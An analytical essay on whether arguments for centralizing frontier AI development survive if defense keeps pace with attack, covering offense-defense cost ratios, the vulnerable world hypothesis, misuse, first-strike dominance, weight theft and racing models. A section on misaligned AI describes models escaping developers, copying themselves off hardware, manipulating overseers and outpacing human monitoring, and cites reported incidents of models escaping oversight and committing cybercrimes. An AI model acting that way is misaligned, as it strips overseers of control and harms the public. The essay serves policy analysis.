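# Which arguments for centralizing AI control survive if defense keeps pace with attack

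## What would centralizing AI control mean, and what is a defense-favoring world?

Centralizing AI control means placing the development or release of the most capable AI under one project or one deciding authority. The alternative is multipolar development, in which several developers build frontier AI and each decides independently what to train and release. This is roughly the present arrangement. A frontier developer is an organization that can train AI systems at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

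People favor centralizing AI control for different reasons. Some expect AI to make attack so much easier than defense that leaving the technology in many hands would be unsafe. Others worry that rival developers may skimp on safety to keep up, or fail to agree on a pause they all want, and that each additional developer may add another chance of someone building a system that goes wrong. Some also argue that one project would waste less computing power and talent than five. The first argument explicitly depends on a claim about attack and defense. It is less clear whether the others do, so we can test them by supposing that defenders can keep up and seeing how much of each argument remains.

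### Four forms of centralization

The most direct form of centralized control is a national project, usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes such a project its first recommendation. The Commission, a twelve-member body that advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain. Congress would give the executive branch funded, multiyear authority to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders first.

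Those measures would not create a single project in the strict sense, meaning one national or international organization that alone may build frontier AI within its territory. The contracts would go to more than one company, and the recommendation does not ban training a rival model outside the program. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a government might go further. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept certain contracts. A government that used those powers to take most of the necessary computing hardware could end frontier training elsewhere without owning any AI company, though Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice. The Commission wanted American leadership in AGI, and a project founded for that purpose could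 centralize development without making it any more careful.

Governments can also take control by degrees. R Street, a think tank that opposes nationalization, distinguishes a "hard" version, where the state owns the companies outright, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes. It reports one concrete proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders, for the government to own half of each large AI company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a likely American sequence that starts with visibility (mandatory reporting, testing, disclosure of computing clusters). Next comes conditional permission, where officials must approve certain deployments, and then operational integration with defense and intelligence agencies. Formal takeover would come last, and probably only after a crisis. Companies still make the decisions when they only have to report, so control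 becomes centralized somewhere in the second stage, once the government can refuse a deployment.

By mid-2026 the United States was somewhere between those first two stages. According to The Cairo Review, an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing but let developers voluntarily give the government access to new models through a 30-day process before release. Access to Fable 5, a public model from Anthropic, was then restricted for a time at the government's behest because officials believed users could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic held that the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. No law settled who had final authority, and cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised an answer.

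An international project would put several governments behind one developer. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the research organization Forethought proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and its partners would have real influence over a small number of decisions. Forethought observes that proposals of this type generally require all frontier development to happen inside the project, which makes them centralizing.

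The last form leaves many developers in business but centralizes permission to operate or to release models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026 but had not yet introduced as a bill, is modeled on the licensing of national banks. Congress itself would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more may do business, a new federal authority would charter smaller companies, and developers could not release a high-risk system until federal officials approved it (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Other proposals would let the government block a model without requiring its developer to hold a license. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).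 Anthropic's own draft is much narrower. Under it, the Department of Commerce would ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if the danger were foreseeable, near, and great enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). It is unclear whether any of these proposals will become law, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expected divided government to leave both the scope and the timing of AI legislation uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

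An argument for one form of centralization may not support another. If pooling hardware and researchers saves a great deal, that supports a single project but not a release authority, which pools nothing. If the problem is that any one of ten companies can release a dangerous model, a release authority might solve it while all ten stay in business. A person can even want both one authority over AI and more AI companies. Jayapal's framework would break companies up by forbidding any company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

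### The offense-defense balance as a ratio of costs

The idea that attack or defense can "have the advantage" comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Writers on cyberattacks and biological weapons use the same ratio but replace taking territory with some other harm.

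Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a hospital group's computers for a week. The hospitals spend $2 million a year on security, and the gang would have to spend $6 million to get past it. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 3:1, which favors defense. Then the gang gets an AI tool that finds software flaws cheaply. If the hospitals change nothing, the gang's cost falls to $500,000 and the ratio becomes 1:4, which favors offense. If the hospitals run the same tool on their own software and fix what it finds, while still spending $2 million, the gang's cost rises again, perhaps above $6 million.

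Offense dominance is the condition in which causing a given harm costs much less than preventing it. This comparison leaves out how much money each side has. A hospital group a hundred times richer than the gang attacking it can afford to spend four dollars on defense for every dollar the gang spends. A village clinic targeted by a foreign intelligence service may go bankrupt even if the service has to spend three dollars for every dollar the clinic spends. A defense-favoring world is therefore best defined by its outcome: defenders can keep the harm from AI-aided attacks tolerable at a cost they can afford. Some attacks in such a world can still cost less to launch than to stop.

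A second reason to prefer the outcome to the ratio is that a shift toward defense may not make everyone safer. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare follows a U-shape as the advantage moves from offense to defense. A strong defensive advantage is best, because a little spending on arms keeps the peace. The middle is worst, because deterrence takes large arsenals and the wars that still happen are big. A strong offensive advantage is also bad, but its wars tend to be shorter and smaller. The model covers only two states, not gangs or AI developers, but it suggests that somewhat better defense shouldn't be treated as equivalent to defense that holds.

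### Why there is no single balance

The offense-defense balance depends on who is attacking, what the target is and what the attacker wants. People often talk as though the world had a single balance that AI is about to tip, and The Course Correct, an essay series on misconceptions about the subject, begins by rebutting this idea with an example of invented countries whose weapons stay the same throughout. When one country invades a mountainous neighbor to seize half its land, the ratio is 3:1 in the defender's favor. If the invader wants all the land, the ratio drops to 1:1, because the defender must spread a small population over the whole territory. Against a different, more exposed neighbor, the ratio is 1:2 in the attacker's favor. If the mountainous country is the invader, the ratio is 1:6, because it has built its army for attack and its target is exposed.

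When two rivals could each strike first, The Course Correct multiplies the ratios for the two directions, so 3:1 and 1:6 combine to give 1:2. Both countries then have some reason to prefer attack, even the one that is bad at it, because defending itself would cost even more. This could apply to two nuclear powers, but not to a lone terrorist and a hospital, because only the terrorist would attack.

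The balance also varies by domain. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same AI system can favor offense in one application and defense in another. They think offense often starts with an edge, because exploiting one weakness takes less planning and coordination than covering all of them. That seems right as a tendency, but they base it on examples, not measurements, and such a tendency can reverse when both sides spend more.

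Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, work out when it reverses. Their clearest case is the hunt for zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let a system contain N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. The expected number of zero days is

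E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker's average number of zero days is the number of flaws it finds times the chance that the defender has missed any given one. If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker averages 0.9 zero days at one unit of effort each and 1.6 at two. The average peaks at 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten, when the defender has found every flaw. More effort on both sides helps the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find it in ground invasions too, where thin defensive lines leave gaps that thicker lines close.

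The model applies directly to AI because better AI tools for finding flaws act like extra effort on both sides. But it makes the strong assumption that the two sides search at random and independently of each other. If both use similar tools and so find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula implies. The model also assumes a fixed number of flaws, which favors the defender, since real programmers add new ones all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe are therefore optimistic about the long run only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

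Other domains need not follow the curve. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and half the interceptors miss, about five missiles out of ten will get through, or about fifty out of a hundred. Growth on both sides seems to favor the attacker at every scale here, because interceptors get in one another's way if a ship fires too many. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure about drone swarms. They leave attacks with pathogens to later work, which is unfortunate because biological weapons are among the worst things people fear from AI.

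Defense could therefore keep pace with attack in software but not in disease, or fall behind for several years and then catch up. Assuming a defense-favoring world means assuming that defenders cope in every domain where failure would be catastrophic. This is a strong assumption, and nobody has shown it to be true.

### The Hobbesian argument, and a test for the others

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people with no common power over them live in permanent fear, because even the weakest can find a way to kill the strongest. His remedy was a sovereign whom everyone obeys. The argument for centralizing AI that leans most heavily on attack and defense has the same shape, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a well-known relative of it. Reconstructed in steps, it runs:

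1. Advanced AI will give many independent actors the means to attempt catastrophic attacks.
2. Among so many actors, sooner or later at least one will make the attempt.
3. Defenders will be unable to keep the harm tolerable at a cost they can bear. (This premise assumes offense dominance.)
4. So the only way to avoid catastrophe is to keep the means out of most actors' hands.
5. Only a single project or a single authority can do that.
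6. So control of the most capable AI must be concentrated.

The word "attempt" in the first premise is deliberate. Advocates often say that "many people will be able to kill millions," which sounds like a statement about what AI can do but already assumes the third premise. People are not able to kill millions if vaccines, patches and police work stop their attacks.

An essay in the Cairo Review nearly makes this leap. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks, and the essay concludes that in doing so the company conceded the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. But Anthropic also gave Mythos to selected organizations responsible for critical software to use for defense, which makes sense only if defense has a chance. The episode is decent evidence for the first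 premise but leaves the third unresolved.

To test each argument for centralization, we assume that defense keeps pace with attack, remove any premise that contradicts this, and check whether the remaining premises still support the conclusion. This shows whether the argument depends on defense falling behind, but not whether it is correct. An argument that passes may still rest on a false picture of how companies behave. Defense may well fall behind in the actual world, so an argument that fails could still be right.

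Some arguments for centralizing AI control depend on assumptions about defense that are hard to see. One argument is that more developers mean more chances for someone to build a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Attackers are not part of this argument, but concluding that catastrophe would follow requires assuming that the rest of the world could not contain the system.

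### Three things that "defense keeps pace" could mean

The most familiar kind of defense is holding off criminals, terrorists and hostile states that use AI. Their motives are not new, and many of the remedies are familiar too, such as fixing software, stockpiling vaccines and catching attackers.

Defending against a misaligned AI that has escaped its developer is different from defending against human attackers, though some measures, such as patching servers, help against both. Much of ordinary security relies on deterrence, and it is far from clear that the threat of prison or retaliation would restrain an AI. Defenders would probably also rely on their own AI systems, which might have the same faults as the escaped one. Course Correct mentions a conflict with an autonomous, misaligned system as a case where defenders might feel pressure to strike first, and it isn't obvious that striking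 first would still count as defense. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill also separates the two dangers, listing biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control as separate grounds for a halt.

A developer's control over its own systems is a third matter, separate from defense in the sense used so far. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that catastrophic risks can arise during training or internal use, before any release. A sufficiently powerful model could copy itself off the company's hardware, manipulate the people overseeing it, or speed up AI research beyond what humans can monitor. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Senate leaders in September with many other organizations and cited recent incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. Society could have excellent defenses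 against hackers and pathogens while a developer had no idea what its newest model was doing, and customers could commit crimes with models that their developers fully control.

Even if defense holds, developers may therefore still be unable to control their own systems, and defenders who can hold off people may be unable to hold off an escaped AI. The Hobbesian argument set out above is about people, so to assess it we need only assume that defenders can hold off human attackers. For arguments about misaligned AI, we have to specify whether defenders can also hold off an escaped AI, because an argument may well survive if they can't and fail if they can.

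## Which arguments for centralization fail if defense keeps pace?

Four arguments for centralizing AI depend on attackers beating defenders. The first is that some invention will let almost anyone devastate civilization. The second is that capable models will spread to people who misuse them. The third is that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could disarm everyone else. The fourth is that spies will steal the models of any developer too small to guard them. The attackers in all four are people, from lone terrorists to governments, so the arguments fail if defenders can hold off human attackers.

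### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The paper's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists only learned this by investigating.

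Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no global institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many actors follow their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident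 that it is false.

Good defense removes only some of the kinds of vulnerability Bostrom describes. It clearly removes "easy nukes", in which mass destruction becomes easy enough for the apocalyptic residual to carry out, but the defense has to be extraordinarily good. Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If 8,000 people each attack one city and defenders stop 99 percent of them, 80 attacks still succeed. If defenders stop 99.99 percent, fewer than one succeeds on average. Bostrom himself says this vulnerability ends once people can affordably stop the explosions from causing unacceptable damage, which is close to the definition of a defense-favoring world.

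A "safe first strike" vulnerability arises when a few powerful states have strong reasons to use weapons they already possess. Suppose a new technology made nuclear submarines easy to track. Each side could then destroy the other's means of retaliation, and each might strike for fear that the other would. If both sides can protect their submarines, that incentive disappears. But Bostrom puts a second case under the same heading, in which nobody attacks anyone. Developers race to build superintelligence, and the leader must either launch its system before it is safe or give up the lead to someone who will take bigger risks. Defenses against hackers and terrorists don't remove the pressure to launch early.

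They also don't help with "worse global warming", where many people each do slight damage for private gain and the total is devastating. Bostrom's last kind is an accident, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Good defense doesn't remove this risk either, but the risk adds little to the case for centralization. Bostrom reserves the category for bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead, so a single project could make the same mistake.

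Bostrom considers four general remedies. Halting technological development everywhere is hardly realistic and would be ruinous if it worked, though he favors slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Changing people's motives would do little if mass destruction were easy, because a few remaining attackers may be enough to cause it. He guesses that halving the number of people who would cause such destruction would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. This leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors in real time. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

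Neither remedy is a single AI project. Bostrom's hypothesis supports centralized AI only if controlling who builds or releases frontier AI would keep the destructive capability out of circulation. He notes that restricting access works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that discussions of the hypothesis often treat a hegemon with universal surveillance as the only solution. He would rather strengthen potential victims' defenses, or "armor the sheep", than hunt down every potential attacker. A commenter doubts that anyone will build those defenses in time, since even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

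The vulnerable world hypothesis therefore depends partly on offense dominance. Without it, the hypothesis no longer covers cases in which someone gains by striking first or can kill millions with few resources, but it still applies when ordinary incentives lead people to impose risks on everyone else.

### Misuse once capable models spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner disputes a form of the Hobbesian argument. This form concerns terrorists and other bad actors who use AI to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Its advocates conclude that the only way to manage the risk is to stop capable models from spreading. In a prominent version, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose tracking advanced chips, securing models' weights (their learned parameters) and building in safeguards against misuse. A single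 project, or an authority that can refuse releases, would pursue the same goal more thoroughly.

Toner accepts that people will attempt such attacks and that society can't reliably stop them at present, but she rejects the conclusion. Each new leading model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A task that once took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage is a fixed level of capability, so regulators who want to contain it would have to monitor a few data centers at first and eventually laptops. Toner compares this to a hypothetical nuclear weapon that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

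The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, enforcement took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI spreads gets less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. An authority that responded by allowing only one developer would have to suppress more potential developers every year, including those abroad, because falling costs keep creating them. It would also have to prevent every release of open weights, where a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to run and modify,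 because nobody can undo publication.

There is reason to doubt that lasting centralization would solve misuse, even where attackers have the advantage. Toner instead proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Hospitals and power companies can use that time to fix their software, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund broad vaccines. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release and testing early for dangerous capabilities. Toner doesn't promise that this will work, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil.

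If defenders can keep the harm tolerable, the conclusion no longer follows. There would still be AI-aided fraud, extortion and some murders, but these are problems for the police and the courts, as crimes committed with cars and telephones are. The assumption does require defenders to act. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a technology that favors defense doesn't help companies that don't invest in defense. Keeping pace may also require some control over access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that the cyber balance could tip toward defense if defenders with privileged access automate patching, detection and response at scale. The assumption is harder to support in biology, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage.

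The misuse argument for lasting centralization fails if defense keeps pace, because it depends on attackers outpacing defenders. A short delay before wide release can still make sense if defenders need the time, but it doesn't require centralization, since several developers could each delay their own releases.

### The first to superintelligence

Some people favor a single project because they think that second place will be worthless. Their argument is usually about states, and it has more steps than its advocates tend to spell out:

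1. AI that speeds up AI research will turn a small lead into an enormous one.
2. The leader will use it to build weapons or shields that leave its rivals unable to retaliate.
3. The rivals will be unable to restore their defenses in time.
4. So whoever reaches superintelligence first can dominate everyone else.
5. So one trusted actor must get there first, with the available computing power and talent behind it.

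*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the first premise from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that whether this is right depends on the shape of the growth. If capability doubles every six months, a leader who is six months ahead will always be twice as capable as its rival. But if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader will have doubled three times after ten and a half months, while the rival, which started six months later, won't have finished doubling once. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise warns that laggards may find it practically impossible to catch up for as long as the growth continues.

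A country can widen its lead in AI without being able to disarm its rivals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report the fear that AI could find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Interceptors are defensive, but they would help an aggressor, because a country that can stop retaliation can attack safely. If only the leader's defense improved, everyone else would be less safe. The assumption that defense keeps pace therefore has to mean the countries behind the leader can protect themselves, or at least their ability to retaliate, against it.

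The third premise is false on that assumption, so the argument fails. The assumption has some support. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A government may attack because it wrongly believes it is about to lose its deterrent, so good defenses prevent some wars only if both sides know the defenses are good.

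A leader might also dominate without attacking. If its economy grew much faster than everyone else's for long enough, it could buy what it would otherwise have to conquer, and missile defenses wouldn't prevent that. This danger doesn't depend on offense dominance, but it is a weak argument for creating a single project, because that project would be the most likely to dominate. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists ways to keep a leading developer from pulling too far ahead. Governments could oversee how it trains and uses its models, or make it sell cheap access to models near the frontier. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation as its best one. All of these measures assume that the leader still has competitors.

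The fifth premise is weak too. Even if being first matters, pooling everything may not get the trusted actor there first. Forethought expects that an American merger would prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal American models. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. The argument for centralizing so that a trusted actor can be first works only if offense dominates, at least between the leader and the states behind it. Otherwise, a state can come second without being disarmed.

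### Protecting model weights from theft

A frontier model is very expensive to train but cheap to copy, so anyone who steals the weights gets most of the benefit without paying for the training. One project seems easier to protect than five, because fewer security systems could fail and there would perhaps be fewer models to guard. The project would also have a bigger security budget than any of the five and could probably draw on the government's best protection.

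Forethought accepts these advantages but doubts that they are decisive. A single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it sooner and with more resources, leaving it less time to prepare. It wouldn't necessarily be harder to infiltrate, because merging projects reduces the number of security systems but may not reduce the number of employees and buildings, and a spy needs only one employee or building to get in. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, and research might make such security cheaper.

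Whether merging AI projects would make theft of model weights less likely depends on figures that nobody has estimated well. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five projects has a 4 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. A merged project could be four times as vulnerable as any one of the five, at 16 percent, and the overall risk would still be slightly lower. If it attracted enough extra spies to raise the risk to 25 percent, the merger would have made theft more likely. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but thieves would be more motivated, with no clear net effect. Centralizing probably does more to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources and would have more reason to try.

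How much this matters depends on what thieves can do with a model. If a terrorist group could use stolen weights to make a pathogen that nobody can contain, even a small reduction in the risk of theft would be very valuable. If defenders can contain the results, a theft costs the developer money and gives criminals a better tool, which is perhaps comparable to the theft of any valuable industrial secret. Forethought also says that protecting weights from bad actors is more important the more AI favors offense.

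Theft by a rival state shortens the leader's lead, which reduces the time the leader can spend on safety before rivals catch up. This matters whether or not stolen models make good weapons. (This concern is in tension with the fear that a leader will disarm everyone, since espionage might prevent that.) The weight-theft argument therefore depends on offense dominance when the worry is terrorists, but not when it is losing a lead to another country.

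### What if attackers have the advantage only for a while?

Some writers think history gives good reason to expect defense to keep pace. The price of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither vanished nor taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people killed in war each year varies enormously but shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to nuclear missiles in that time. One proposed explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader must defend what it captures, so whoever invents a new way to attack has a reason to look for a defense against it. Defenders also spend more when they have more to lose. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier,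 the navy would pay a great deal for something that stops drones.

The evidence that defense keeps pace with attack is weaker than it looks. War deaths don't measure the balance between the two. Defenders had a well-known advantage in the First World War, yet millions died. The internet may look safe partly because businesses would never have put so much of value on it if they couldn't mostly protect it. The historical record also can't include a weapon that ended civilization, because nobody would be here to study it.

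A more important objection is that a temporary advantage may be enough. Many states have conquered or exterminated their neighbors while they had the advantage, and the victims gained nothing when it later disappeared. An attacker who expects its advantage to be brief has a reason to use it quickly. The idea that attackers must also protect themselves may not apply to a misaligned AI, which could poison the air without needing a defense because it doesn't breathe.

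Bostrom suggests thinking of the danger as a risk per month until effective defenses are in place. Suppose that attackers gain an advantage in biology, that each month carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and that defenders need 18 months to catch up. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is about 30 percent, and each month sooner that defenders catch up lowers it by more than one percentage point. Excellent defense afterward doesn't reduce that chance, however long it lasts. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws also includes a dangerous period before defenders catch up.

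The misuse and first-mover arguments fail only if defenders keep the harm tolerable at every point while AI is improving, not just on average or in the end. This is much harder to be confident about than a long-run trend. But a temporary gap in defense justifies only a temporary remedy. If vaccines against AI-designed pathogens are two years away, the misuse argument supports restricting the relevant capability for about two years. It would support permanent control only if adequate protection were never possible, which Bostrom thinks may be true of nuclear weapons.

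## In theory, does competition make AI developers less careful?

One of the main arguments for centralizing AI control is that competition pushes developers to launch unsafe systems before their rivals do. In a race to the bottom, each developer cuts back on safety because it expects its rivals to gain if it doesn't. A single project would have no rivals within its own territory, so it would have less reason to hurry.

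Several researchers have modeled when competition would make developers less careful. In three of the models discussed here, competition makes AI more dangerous. In a fourth, competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated. The results differ mostly because of different assumptions about who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

### Cutting corners to finish first

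*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

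The winner gets a payoff of 1 if its AI succeeds, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. A team can have a high e without any ill will, for example if it is a company that would go bankrupt if it came second.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, each team knows both numbers, and enmity is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.6, which is the gap between the teams (0.3) divided by enmity. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth about 0.3 to the second team, because its AI would succeed only 30 percent of the time. Losing is also worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader were any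 more careful, the second team would gain by undercutting it. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If enmity were 1, the leader would choose 0.3 and the chance would be 70 percent.

The leader can be completely safe without being overtaken only if its lead over the runner-up is at least e. Extra teams are dangerous here because they tend to shrink that lead.

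The calculation is different if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = µ / (e × n)

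or complete safety if that number is above 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the care each one takes, unless they were already comfortably at complete safety. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. When µ is large, skipping precautions gains a team little ground.

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk of disaster. For µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these figures:

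| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. Teams that know they are weak have a reason to gamble, and so do teams that know a rival is close. The race is always safest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Forcing developers to reveal their progress to one another might therefore backfire, though reporting only to a government need not.

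Adding teams can reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only the weak teams cut corners. A weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as an exception and recommend encouraging teams to merge.

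The model also suggests why a merger within one country might achieve little. Suppose five companies with enmity of 0.5 become two national projects, and the governments behind them care twice as much about who wins. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk in the table falls only from 45 percent to 42 percent. Nobody has measured enmity between AI developers, so the exact figures mean little, but a merger that leaves fewer racers can also make them more hostile.

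A team with no rivals would choose s = 1 and face no risk, because the model assumes any team can make its system completely safe by working more slowly. This assumption makes a single project look safer than it may be, since its staff might not know how to make the system safe, however long they took.

Developers could also lower enmity without merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a promise by each developer to donate a share of any extremely large profits. Suppose the winner must give half its prize to causes that all the developers like fairly well (an enmity of 0.2 toward the donations). An enmity of 1 between developers then effectively falls to about 0.56, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.3. Bova and colleagues find that developers have the most to gain from such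 a promise when the race is most dangerous. The developers would still have to trust the winner to pay, and by then it might be powerful enough to refuse.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, luck determines each developer's capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has each firm divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

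In this model, splitting the same amount of computing power among more firms leads them to shift some of it from safety to speed. If one firm holds all of an industry's computing power and moves a tenth of it from safety to speed, it reaches AGI sooner, but it would have been first anyway. If four firms hold a quarter each, a firm that moves a tenth of its share also improves its chance of beating the other three. All four have this extra reason to shift computing power to speed, and when they all do, none gains on the others. AGI arrives earlier and is more likely to be catastrophic.

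Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to benefit. Racing at a loss is rational for a firm that expects someone else to build AGI if it doesn't, because losing the race would be worse. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise earns the winner 80 and the losers nothing. The winner can expect −10 and each loser −50, although every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them all at 0.

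UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests in an article about the paper that this may explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. It would also explain why they ask for regulation. A firm that wants to be more careful but would lose too much by acting alone benefits from a rule that also binds its rivals.

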